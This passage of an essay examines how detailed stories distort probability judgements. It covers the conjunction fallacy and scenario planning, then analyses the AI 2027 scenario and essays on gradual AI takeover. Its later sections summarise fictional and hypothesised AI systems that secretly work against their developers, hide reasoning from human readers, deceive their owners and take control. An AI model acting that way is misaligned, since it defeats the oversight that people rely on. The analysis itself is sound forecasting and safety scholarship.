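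The same story can have a good frame and a bad one. Flowerree recalls a poster of St George that was popular in the dorm rooms of women students in the American South. The student was meant to think of herself as the princess, and that frame led to the conclusion that she should wait for a strong man to rescue her.

The model suits stories about the future because it doesn't require the story to have come true. A claim that something could happen may be correct even if events go another way. The model's weakness is that it can be hard to tell whether a frame is reliable. A supervisor who has watched many students finish dissertations, or fail to, can judge whether St George is a helpful comparison. For a decision that comes up once, there are no earlier cases to consult, and someone can easily make up a version in which the dragon wins. Flowerree concedes that narratives clash, that we may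 have no good reason to prefer one to another, and that they tend to support those already in power. The Berlin commission illustrates the last point, since its members all reasoned from their own long careers in German science.

### One imagined future at a time

In psychology, *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2022) asks how people decide anything when they don't know what could happen. The standard answer is that they weigh outcomes by their probabilities. If a burglar thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and values capture at −8 and success at +3, the expected value is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8, so he should go ahead. Johnson and his colleagues object that people usually don't have these numbers and often can't even list the outcomes. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to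 invent the wheel."

They propose that people use narratives instead. A widow who hears a noise at night considers whether it was a burglar or the cat, and settles on the explanation that feels right. She runs that story forward, imagining what will happen if she ignores the noise or goes to look with a baseball bat. She chooses according to how she feels about each imagined future, and that feeling keeps her going when she has doubts on the stairs. People pass pieces of these stories to one another, so groups can come to share them.

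This is a plausible description of how people use what they think happened to imagine what will happen, but its best-known predecessor rests on experiments about the past. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave people realistic trial evidence and found that they reached verdicts by building a story of the crime. Scrambling the order of the evidence made a story harder to build and changed the verdicts considerably. These jurors were explaining something that had already happened, and no later event corrected them.

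Johnson and colleagues probably go too far in ruling out probabilities. A probability can express how confident someone is even without a list of similar cases, and professional forecasters give odds on single political events that others can score afterwards. Writing down a number also helps people notice that they have changed their minds, which a feeling of conviction may not do. Velleman's warning about audiences who mistake a satisfying story for knowledge applies more strongly here, because on this theory people usually choose a story because it feels right. Johnson and colleagues aim to show that such decisions are reasonable given human limits, which is a lower standard than showing that the imagined futures tend to come true.

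Johnson and colleagues also hold that people typically imagine only one future for each choice they are considering, which matters more for Beatty's account. The widow, for example, imagines a single line of events following from each of her two options. If this is right, people who reason forward with stories leave out most of what Beatty values in them, because they consider the choice in front of them and miss the later points at which events could go differently. The Berlin commission seems to have done this. Its members compared two arrangements for the institute, and when Grüneberg withdrew they had no other candidate who could keep the joint plan going.

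### What carries over to the future

A writer can deliberately restore the later forks, as some AI scenario writers do. The table compares Darwin's voyage, as told by a historian, with the future of the Berlin institute, as the commission could have told it in 1959.

| Part of the story | Darwin's voyage, told afterwards | The Berlin institute, told in 1959 | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
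| Junctures | The historian finds them by asking where the voyage was in doubt. | The members could see the appointment coming. They could not mark a juncture that nobody expected. | Partly |
| Alternatives | Darwin's refusal shows that staying at home was open to him. | Both plans were still open as far as anyone knew, but the members had to judge whether each was workable. | Yes |
| Dependence | What happened after Wedgwood's letter is on record. What would have happened without it rests on generalisations. | "If we appoint both men, the two fields will help each other" rests on generalisations, and so does every claim about the other plan. | Yes, with weaker support |
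| An outcome that picks out the relevant events | Darwin sailed, so the letter matters. | The members chose what to mention by what they hoped for, such as a Nobel Prize. | No |
| Evidence of which branch events took | Letters and the ship's records show it. | None existed until Grüneberg withdrew. | No |

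## What a detailed story does to judgements of probability

In 1959 the members of the Berlin commission did not know how events would turn out, so they had to judge which future was likelier. Several expected politicians to go on paying for research on human heredity, and Karl Thomas supported the prediction with a story about a growing welfare state. Many listeners would find the prediction more convincing with the welfare state included. But the chance that the welfare state will grow *and* politicians will keep paying cannot be higher than the chance that they will keep paying for whatever reason.

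This follows from the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

and since P(B | A), the probability of B once A has happened, is never more than 1, P(A and B) is never more than P(A). The rule holds whether or not the two events have anything to do with each other. Adding a detail to a story can therefore never raise the probability that the whole story is true, and any detail that is less than certain lowers it.

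In Forster's example, "the king died and then the queen died" is more probable than "the king died and then the queen died of grief", because the queen might have died of something else. A writer who turns a list of events into a story usually has to add claims about how they were connected, and each claim could be false.

### Why the longer story seems likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people's judgements obey the rule. Their best-known example is Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer must be wrong, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent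 chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge the probability of a description by how well it fits Linda, and adding feminism improves the fit.

Linda's case involves a character sketch and no sequence of events, but another of their experiments comes closer to storytelling. Students read about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In a second version, Mr F. had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, and the proportion making the error fell to 29 per cent. Both versions added the same likely fact, so much of the error seems to have come from the connection between age and heart attacks. The two versions differ much as a narrative differs from a chronicle.

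Adding a motive has a similar effect. In one problem the police are investigating John P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling. Some students ranked the probability that he had killed an employee, and others the probability that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. In the first group, 23 per cent thought he was more likely to have done this than to be a drug addict. In the second group 50 per cent did, although he could also have killed for revenge or in self-defence. Historians who guess at a motive that no document records may make their account more convincing in the same way.

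### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Poland was under martial law, so an invasion was easy to imagine.

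The table gives the average estimates, along with those for two similar pairs of events. The students who judged the flood did so in April 1982. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added | The added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47% | Russia invades Poland |
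| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36% | Oil prices rise dramatically |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1% | Earthquake in California |

The forecasters rated the break in relations more than three times as likely when it came with an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how probable an effect would be if its cause occurred than how probable it is that both will occur. Suppose an invasion had a probability of 1 per cent and would have led to a break 30 per cent of the time, while the chance of a break without an invasion was 0.1 per cent. The probability of both events is then 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent, and the probability of a break by any route is about 0.4 per cent. But someone who pictures tanks crossing the Polish border, and then wonders whether relations would survive, is thinking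 about the 30 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman think this higher figure raises the person's estimate of the probability of both events, even if the person knows that the two probabilities are different.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman call this kind of result a conjunction error, and reserve "fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly and still judge the more detailed one more probable. The two averages cannot both be right, but they don't show which is wrong. Some people in the first group may not have thought of Poland, and the story may have reminded the second group of a danger the first had underrated. Neither event happened in 1983, but this tells us little because both estimates were below 1 per cent.

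### How people read the question

Critics have argued that many of these answers are not mistakes. The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) argued that on one respectable view, probabilities are frequencies in a long series of cases, so the laws of probability do not apply to a single person such as Linda. Other critics have argued that people may misread the wording. People who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. They may also take "probable" to mean plausible, or "and" to mean "or".

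Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out some of these readings. When they changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57 per cent still rated the longer statement higher. They also ran a version that never used the word "probable". Students bet on which short sequence of colours would turn up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could not turn up unless the first did too. Of the students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had a more typical share of green. That choice lowered their chance of winning 25 dollars, and it is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of a word.

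Both sides agree that people make fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had them and were over 55, 65 per cent of students gave the second a higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men, only 25 per cent made this error. Gigerenzer and his colleagues took such results as support for their view that people reason well about frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had reported the effect themselves. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the claims and counterclaims.

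Later experiments narrowed the dispute but did not end it. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, one of the critics, ran experiments together with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The error appeared under some wordings and conditions but not others, and the two sides still interpreted it differently. In 2004 Katya Tentori and colleagues asked whether a person picked at random from the Scandinavian population was most likely to have blond hair, to have blond hair and blue eyes, or to have blond hair but not blue eyes. The third option made it unnatural to read the first as excluding blue eyes, but many people still chose the second.

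These disputes matter less for the forecasters in Istanbul. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion. People who read a story about the future usually have no shorter version to compare it with either. Tversky and Kahneman found that, in the plainest form of the Linda test, training in statistics helped people who saw both statements but not people who saw only one.

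### Working through several stories

If one detailed story makes its own events seem too likely, it might help to tell several. Companies have used scenario planning, in which people imagine several futures and consider how a plan would fare in each, since Royal Dutch Shell took it up in the late 1960s. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether it makes people less overconfident. He had MBA students give ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so the true figure falls outside them far more often than they expect. After working with scenarios, the students widened their ranges.

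Schoemaker thought that scenario planning uses one bias to counter another. A manager who is sure that oil will stay cheap may ignore a bare statement that the price could triple. A detailed story of how that could happen seems more likely than it should, which may be enough to make the manager prepare for it. But Schoemaker later noted, in *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review), that people's ranges can shrink when they have to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they don't believe the reasons they come up with. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) observe in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that Schoemaker's study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges anyway on a second attempt.

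In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast quantities such as the world's population over the next fifty years. Those who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none, and two conflicting scenarios did not make people less confident than one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people made more extreme forecasts for a best or worst case when they had also seen the opposite case, although what would happen in one case does not logically depend on whether someone has described the other.

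The difference may lie in who writes the stories. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, reviewed earlier experiments and noticed that people who made up their own alternatives became less confident, while people who were given alternatives by a researcher became more confident. But their own experiments showed that people can write a story and then ignore it. Students described how they would complete an assignment in the worst case, in the best case, or realistically. The realistic stories looked much like the best cases. When the students then predicted when they would finish, those who had written worst cases were no more cautious than the others. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of them did. People did take pessimistic stories into account when predicting how long somebody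 else would take.

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making real decisions at workshops for American transport agencies. Shippers, planners and others judged whether to build particular roads, railways or port facilities to meet needs over the next thirty years. The researchers used stratified random sampling to assign each expert one of several scenarios, which the expert worked through for part of the day before seeing the others. At the two workshops where the researchers compared judgements from before and after this exercise, the experts' average confidence hardly changed, but 55 per cent of individual judgements changed at one workshop and 69 per cent at the other. Experts came to favour an investment more if it was useful in their assigned scenario and less if it was not.

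These workshops had no control group either, but the shift is notable because the experts had no new evidence that their own scenario was likelier than the others. Working through the story seems to have been enough to change their judgements. The experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of making some investments, which makes sense if several futures are possible and nobody knows how likely each is.

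### When the probabilities add up to more than one

Philip Tetlock followed experts' political and economic predictions for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, he usually asked experts to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. Foxes forecast better and were more willing to learn. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their views by about 59 per cent of the amount the laws of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent.

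Tetlock also asked experts to work through detailed scenarios, including ways in which Canada might hold together or break up. He hoped this would make them more open-minded, but as they considered more detailed versions of each future, they rated the various possibilities as more likely, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. For example, an expert who considers three such outcomes one at a time might give them probabilities of 50, 40 and 35 per cent. Each figure might be defensible on its own, but they add up to 125 per cent, so at least one is too high. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs, who tended to dismiss stories that didn't fit their big idea.

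The same thing can happen with judgements of the past. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow reported in 2001 that experts who considered in detail how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended differently rated the other endings as more likely. Hindsight bias makes people underrate such alternatives, so considering them in detail may help correct it. But if merely describing alternatives makes them seem more likely, a history full of sideshadows may lead readers to think the outcome was more fragile than it was.

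Adding up the probabilities can catch the error. Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament in which some participants learned to develop scenarios and others learned about probability. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the scenario training included a reminder that the options' probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. He counts the tournament's training, which took less than an hour a year, as a rare case in which teaching people about biases improved their decisions.

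### Eight likely steps and ten unlikely paths

Two short calculations show how far a story's probability can be from that of its ending. In the first, a story has eight steps, each with a probability of 80 per cent once all the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

After three steps the probability is already close to a half, and by the end the odds are about five to one against the story. A reader who believes the whole story because each next event seems likely has made a mistake. For the story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of nearly 92 per cent.

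In the second, an outcome can come about by ten different paths, only one of which can happen, and each has a probability of 5 per cent. The probability of the outcome is

10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Anyone who told one of these ten stories would have a 95 per cent chance of being wrong about how things would go, but the outcome would still be as likely as not. If events then ruled out only that path, the outcome's probability would fall from 50 to about 47 per cent, because the other nine paths would account for 45 of the remaining 95 percentage points. This calculation assumes that no two of the paths can both happen. If the ten were independent events, several of which could happen together, the probability of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

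Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will tend to overestimate the chance that a plan succeeds when it needs a series of likely steps, and underestimate the chance that it fails when failure can happen in many unlikely ways. The eight-step story is more engaging than any of the ten paths, but the outcome of the ten is about three times as probable. Sterelny's robust outcomes can also be reached in many ways. If the First World War could have started in many different ways, an accurate forecast of it in 1912 would have needed no story about Sarajevo, and that story, told in advance, would have been unlikely to come true.

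The first sum is compatible with Farrell's argument that detail improves a narrative explanation because each event makes the outcome more probable. She is concerned with the probability of the outcome *given* the events in the story, which can rise with each added event while the probability of the whole story falls. If all eight steps happen, the ending may be 90 per cent likely. But the chance that all eight happen is only 17 per cent, so this story contributes about 15 percentage points to the ending's probability, and anything more must come from other paths.

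Historians can usually add detail without making their account much less probable, because they have evidence for it. In mid-August 1831, it was very improbable that Jenyns would stay in his parish, Darwin would at first refuse the offer, Wedgwood would answer the objections of Darwin's father, and FitzRoy would overlook Darwin's nose. The letters now make most of those steps nearly certain. A scenario writer has no such evidence about the future, so each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true, even when it makes the ending easier to believe.

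### What Beatty's stories leave unweighed

The conjunction rule doesn't conflict with Beatty's claim that narratives are especially good for contingent outcomes. A story about a path events could have taken shows that the outcome was not bound to happen as long as the path was possible, whether its chance was 1 per cent or 40 per cent. But the reader can't tell from the story alone how likely the path was. Earlier it seemed an advantage of prose over a tree diagram that a narrator can give reasons without putting a number on every branch. But readers will form some impression of the probabilities anyway, and the experiments suggest that they will base it partly on how detailed and well connected each alternative is.

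A biographer could spend a chapter on the life Darwin might have led as a clergyman, with a village, a beetle collection and a slowly growing doubt that species were fixed. Each detail would make that particular life less probable, but readers would probably finish the chapter more convinced that he had nearly stayed at home. Darwin's letter of 30 August turning down the voyage is much better evidence of that than anything in the chapter. The biographer would hardly mention that Darwin might have fallen ill in the autumn, that his father might have changed his mind again, or that the Admiralty might have cancelled the voyage. These possibilities wouldn't make much of a story, but together they might have been as likely to keep him at home as anything in the chapter.

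Some people who work with scenarios prefer not to judge how likely they are. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, argues that risk assessments should go beyond probability and lead people to expect surprises. The paper reports a controlled experiment in which people assigned extreme values to clusters of causes under different descriptions of the uncertainty, such as "probable" and "plausible". Expecting surprises is a reasonable aim for a planner, but an agency that can afford only one of two precautions still has to decide which danger is greater. Besides a plausible story about each danger, it would need evidence about how often the steps in such stories follow one another, and an estimate of how much of the danger comes from paths that nobody has described.

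## AI scenarios read as branching narratives

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story about artificial intelligence published in April 2025, is one of the most detailed accounts anyone has written of a possible future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of the work of building their own successors. By October 2027 researchers there suspect that the latest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the company keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems later kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending the company shuts Agent-4 down, and a small group of people keeps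 control of its successors.

The writers say their goal is "predictive accuracy", and the AI Futures Project adds in a note that it hopes the story won't come true. They compare the task to predicting how a third world war would go. They think it is worth attempting because having to fill in every month makes a writer notice questions they could skip in a vaguer forecast, and because concrete predictions let others check later who was right. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out events as a game, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

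In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out specific hypotheses is still valuable, even when they are unlikely. So he accepts that, as the conjunction rule implies, the detail in his own story makes it less likely to be true.

The title caused a different misunderstanding. In November 2025 the writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for very capable AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the event will happen after 2027,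 and her median is 2029. In the story a "superhuman coder", a system that can do the work of the company's best programmer faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027, but Lifland's median for it was 2030.

### Six junctures

The table lists the main junctures before the story splits and, for each, what Beatty would ask about a turning point in the past.

| Juncture | Alternative in the text | Reason to think it was open | What depends on it |
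|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: OpenBrain leads its American rivals by 3–9 months | None | The real gap turned out to be 0–2 months | Whether one company can slow down and stay ahead |
| Mid 2026: China's leader merges the country's AI research into one project | Only his earlier reluctance | It had apparently not happened by August 2026 | How close China comes to OpenBrain |
| February 2027: China steals Agent-2 | Stealing an earlier model instead | The writers explain how a theft could work, but it could also fail, as Russia's attempt does | China's AI is only two months behind in the autumn |
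| March 2027: AI systems stop reasoning in readable text | Yes, in a note | As far as the writers knew, no leading company used the new method in its best models | Whether people can see what the systems are planning |
| August 2027: China's approaches about a treaty lead nowhere | Officials discuss what a treaty could look like | Earlier treaties limited nuclear weapons | Whether either country can stop without losing |
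| October 2027: the committee votes on Agent-4 | A complete second ending | There are arguments on both sides | Whether people stay in control |

AI 2027 gives the vote a whole second storyline, but its clearest case of sideshadowing is the note about March 2027. Many AI systems now write out their reasoning on hard problems, and researchers can read it. In the story, OpenBrain replaces this text with long lists of numbers that the system passes back to itself, which the writers call "neuralese". A token, which is a word or part of one, carries about 17 bits of information, and they estimate that the lists could carry over a thousand times more. But they add in the note that the first systems to automate AI research may still reason mostly in honest English. In that case people would notice hidden goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

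The note therefore describes an alternative and what would depend on it. The slowdown ending relies on the same point. After the vote, OpenBrain trains a new system, Safer-1, which has to reason in English. It makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and its goals are still wrong, but the researchers can read its plans. So the vote matters largely because it lets the company reverse what it did in March. If OpenBrain had kept the readable reasoning, much less might have depended on ten people's vote in October.

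### A vote of six to four

In the slowdown ending the committee votes 6–4, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. In a history, a vote that close would be good evidence that the decision could have gone the other way, as Darwin's letter turning down the *Beagle* is. This vote is invented, but the reader can still weigh the case for each side. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and the Chinese company is two months behind, but the public is furious and the system may be deceiving everyone who relies on it.

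The writers began with the race ending, working one period at a time and choosing what seemed most plausible, without aiming at any particular result. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same committee meeting and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The AI Futures Project says in another note that this was harder, because the writers were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

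This gave them an outcome to guide which events to include, which stories about the future usually lack. A story written towards an outcome describes how things would probably have gone *if* humans kept control. Unlike a forecast, it doesn't estimate how likely humans are to keep control after a vote to slow down. Suppose the chance of keeping control after such a vote is 10 per cent, and half of that comes from paths much like this one. Such paths would then be the most typical good outcome, but their probability after the vote would be only 5 per cent. A reader who sees two endings of similar length may well think they are about equally likely.

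The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written by a critic there, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. If the critic is right that disaster is about as likely after either vote, the vote is dramatic but hardly affects the result, just as the first fork in the tree matters little when C1 can follow from both branches.

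Much still has to go right after the vote. Copies of Agent-4 that can no longer coordinate have to contradict one another, so that researchers learn that it has been hiding its discoveries. The researchers then have about two months to develop a training method that gives a system the intended goals. Early in 2028 the President chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose" over a compromise with China, and no war follows. By April the AI systems have written most of the tests meant to show that their successor is safe. Each of these is another juncture, and the text includes only the favourable branch of each.

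In both the race ending and the slowdown ending, the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. In the race ending, the two systems strike this bargain while deceiving their owners, and it leads to human extinction. In the slowdown ending, the American system reports the negotiations truthfully to the White House, and only the Chinese one betrays its government. Both endings also describe daily life in 2028 in nearly the same words, with rapid growth, new medicines every week and people who are happy to lose their jobs.

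Someone reading the news that year could not tell which ending she was living through. "The treaty ended human control" is a narrative sentence, and it would be true of the signing in only one branch. If prosperity and peace are equally likely in both branches, they are no evidence of which one has happened. The evidence would have to come from inside the AI systems, which is why the choice of whether to make their reasoning readable matters so much.

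### The curve behind the dates

The early date for the superhuman coder rested partly on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and about every four months since. The forecasters thought the doublings might get even faster, and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

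A small calculation shows how much this matters. Going from tasks of one hour to tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes about 11 doublings. At a steady four months each, that is 44 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, the total is

4 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months.

The curve also reaches tasks of infinite length after 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, whatever length it started from. The pseudonymous critic titotal attacked this feature in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing that a forecast that hardly depends on where the trend stands today is determined by the assumed shape of the curve and very little by the data. The critic also pointed out that a curve the team had published did not come from the team's model.

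The forecasters' argument for the shape was that a system that can do every coding task a person can do has no longest task, so its measured horizon has to rise steeply at some point. This is a fair reason to expect a bend, but not to expect it at any particular time. They corrected the graph, and in July 2025 they announced changes that moved the forecast's median a year and a half later. They have since built a new model.

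By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had largely conceded the criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they call the old method serviceable but describe "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up, and the predicted date depends heavily on the answer. They now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies, with revenue and METR's task lengths as further checks. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He counts this as some reason for confidence, though he chose the inputs himself.

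The date when the superhuman coder arrives affects the pace of the story, who makes the decision at each branch point, and what they have to fear from waiting. In the slowdown ending, the Vice President is running for office in 2028, and the committee argues about which candidates may ask the AI for campaign advice. If the coder arrived in 2030, there would be a different president and perhaps a different leading company.

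### Marking the story against events

Because the story gives dates and figures, its writers could check its predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares 15 quantitative predictions with what happened and calculates a pace for each, where 100 per cent means that events moved as fast as the story predicted. Overall, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The table shows some of the comparisons.

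| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

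The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. The forecast of AI's effect on the speed of research did badly, but one of the forecasters explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the effect's starting value. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that its original figure for early 2025 had been too high, since it was made before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

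The latest grading, from August 2026, is slightly more favourable to the scenario. Lifland and colleagues estimate that events are moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo estimates about 75. At that pace, AI would take over coding in mid-2027. In February, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved to mid-2028.

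Pace is a good measure of a trend, since a trend can be late and still be the same trend, but it suits a juncture less well. If a government never makes the decision in the story, it makes little sense to say that it is making it at 75 per cent speed. *AI 2027* has two early claims about junctures that were checkable by August 2026, and both look wrong. The leading American companies stayed much closer together than in the story. The section called "China Wakes Up" describes the Chinese leadership merging the country's AI projects, and Lifland and colleagues judged it "more of a miss" because they thought they would probably have heard about such a merger by then. Two cases can't settle much, but they fit the expectation that a forecaster with a good trend line can still be poor at predicting what governments and companies will do.

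The writers invited others to branch off from the story wherever they thought it went wrong, and offered prizes for the best alternatives. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's own blog, starts from the first juncture in the table. In this version, two strong rivals are one month behind OpenBrain, and events also unfold differently after the company learns that Agent-4 is working against it. This kind of correction is useful because it turns an unstated assumption in the first story into an explicit fork.

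Another critic rejected the whole storyline. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The post records this prediction so that readers can score it. Both forecasts could turn out wrong, since events might follow the trends in *AI 2027* but reach a different juncture.

In August 2026 the forecasters also clarified that their dates are based on progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Before that, they admit, only some of them had assumed this. The change makes the forecast easier to interpret, but it removes the decisions that make *AI 2027* a branching story. A date in mid-2027 now means roughly "if nobody chooses to slow down", and the people who most need the forecast are the ones making that choice.

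The writers stress that the slowdown ending was not a recommendation. They published their own recommendation in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in one year. In the table, this corresponds to the treaty of August 2027, an alternative that the original story mentions and drops.

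### Stories in which no vote matters

The path to disaster in *AI 2027* is easy to tell as a story because it has spies, a leaked memo and a close vote. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 about the stories people tell about AI and the ones they leave out. The scholars thought that the dominant stories swing between threats and miracle cures, while accounts of everyday life with the technology attract less attention because they are less sensational. These are insiders' impressions, not a count of stories. Still, if exciting paths to disaster get written up more often than dull ones, a reader who judges the danger from published scenarios will miss some of it.

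Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a duller path in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In the first half, AI gets very good at reaching goals that people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. As such systems run more of the economy and government, the measures drift further from what people care about and become harder to correct. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

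The second half is more violent but has no decisive choice either. Training might produce systems that seek influence because gaining influence helped them score well. They would behave well as long as that was to their advantage. Christiano expected the breakdown to come at some moment of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together. That trigger would explain as little about the breakdown as the shots fired in Berlin in 1848 explain about the revolution there.

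Jan Kulveit and five co-authors made a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do what these people do more cheaply, that need weakens, and so does the pressure to look after human interests. Competition drives each step, since a firm or country that keeps people in charge falls behind one that doesn't. Losing influence in one area can also lead people to lose it in another, for example when companies run by AI lobby for laws that suit them. All this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system turning against people.

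This is a robust process explanation applied to the future. It argues from general pressures and tells hardly any story. It has no fictional company like OpenBrain and no events set in a particular month, so it has fewer details to get wrong. But it also makes few dated claims, so nobody can give it a score such as 65 per cent.

A claim that an outcome is robust also needs evidence. Someone who says that no single decision would prevent the outcome has to show, for every decision, that people who resisted the pressure would lose. Some groups do hold out against competition, and governments forbid some profitable things, such as selling kidneys. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest measuring how much influence people still have and limiting how much passes to AI, so they don't regard the outcome as inevitable. On their account, there are many small junctures, which matter only if people in many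 places make similar choices.

The good ending of *AI 2027* contains most of the conditions behind the warnings in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.). By 2029 AI and robots are on the way to doing almost all the work, most people live on a basic income, and a tiny group controls the AI. The scenario compares the country to a poor one with giant oil fields, where government revenue no longer depends on what citizens produce. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the same kind of comparison to explain why such governments often neglect their people. The hopeful branch of *AI 2027* could therefore be an early stage of the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, though the two differ on what happens after that ending.

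### A technology that takes decades

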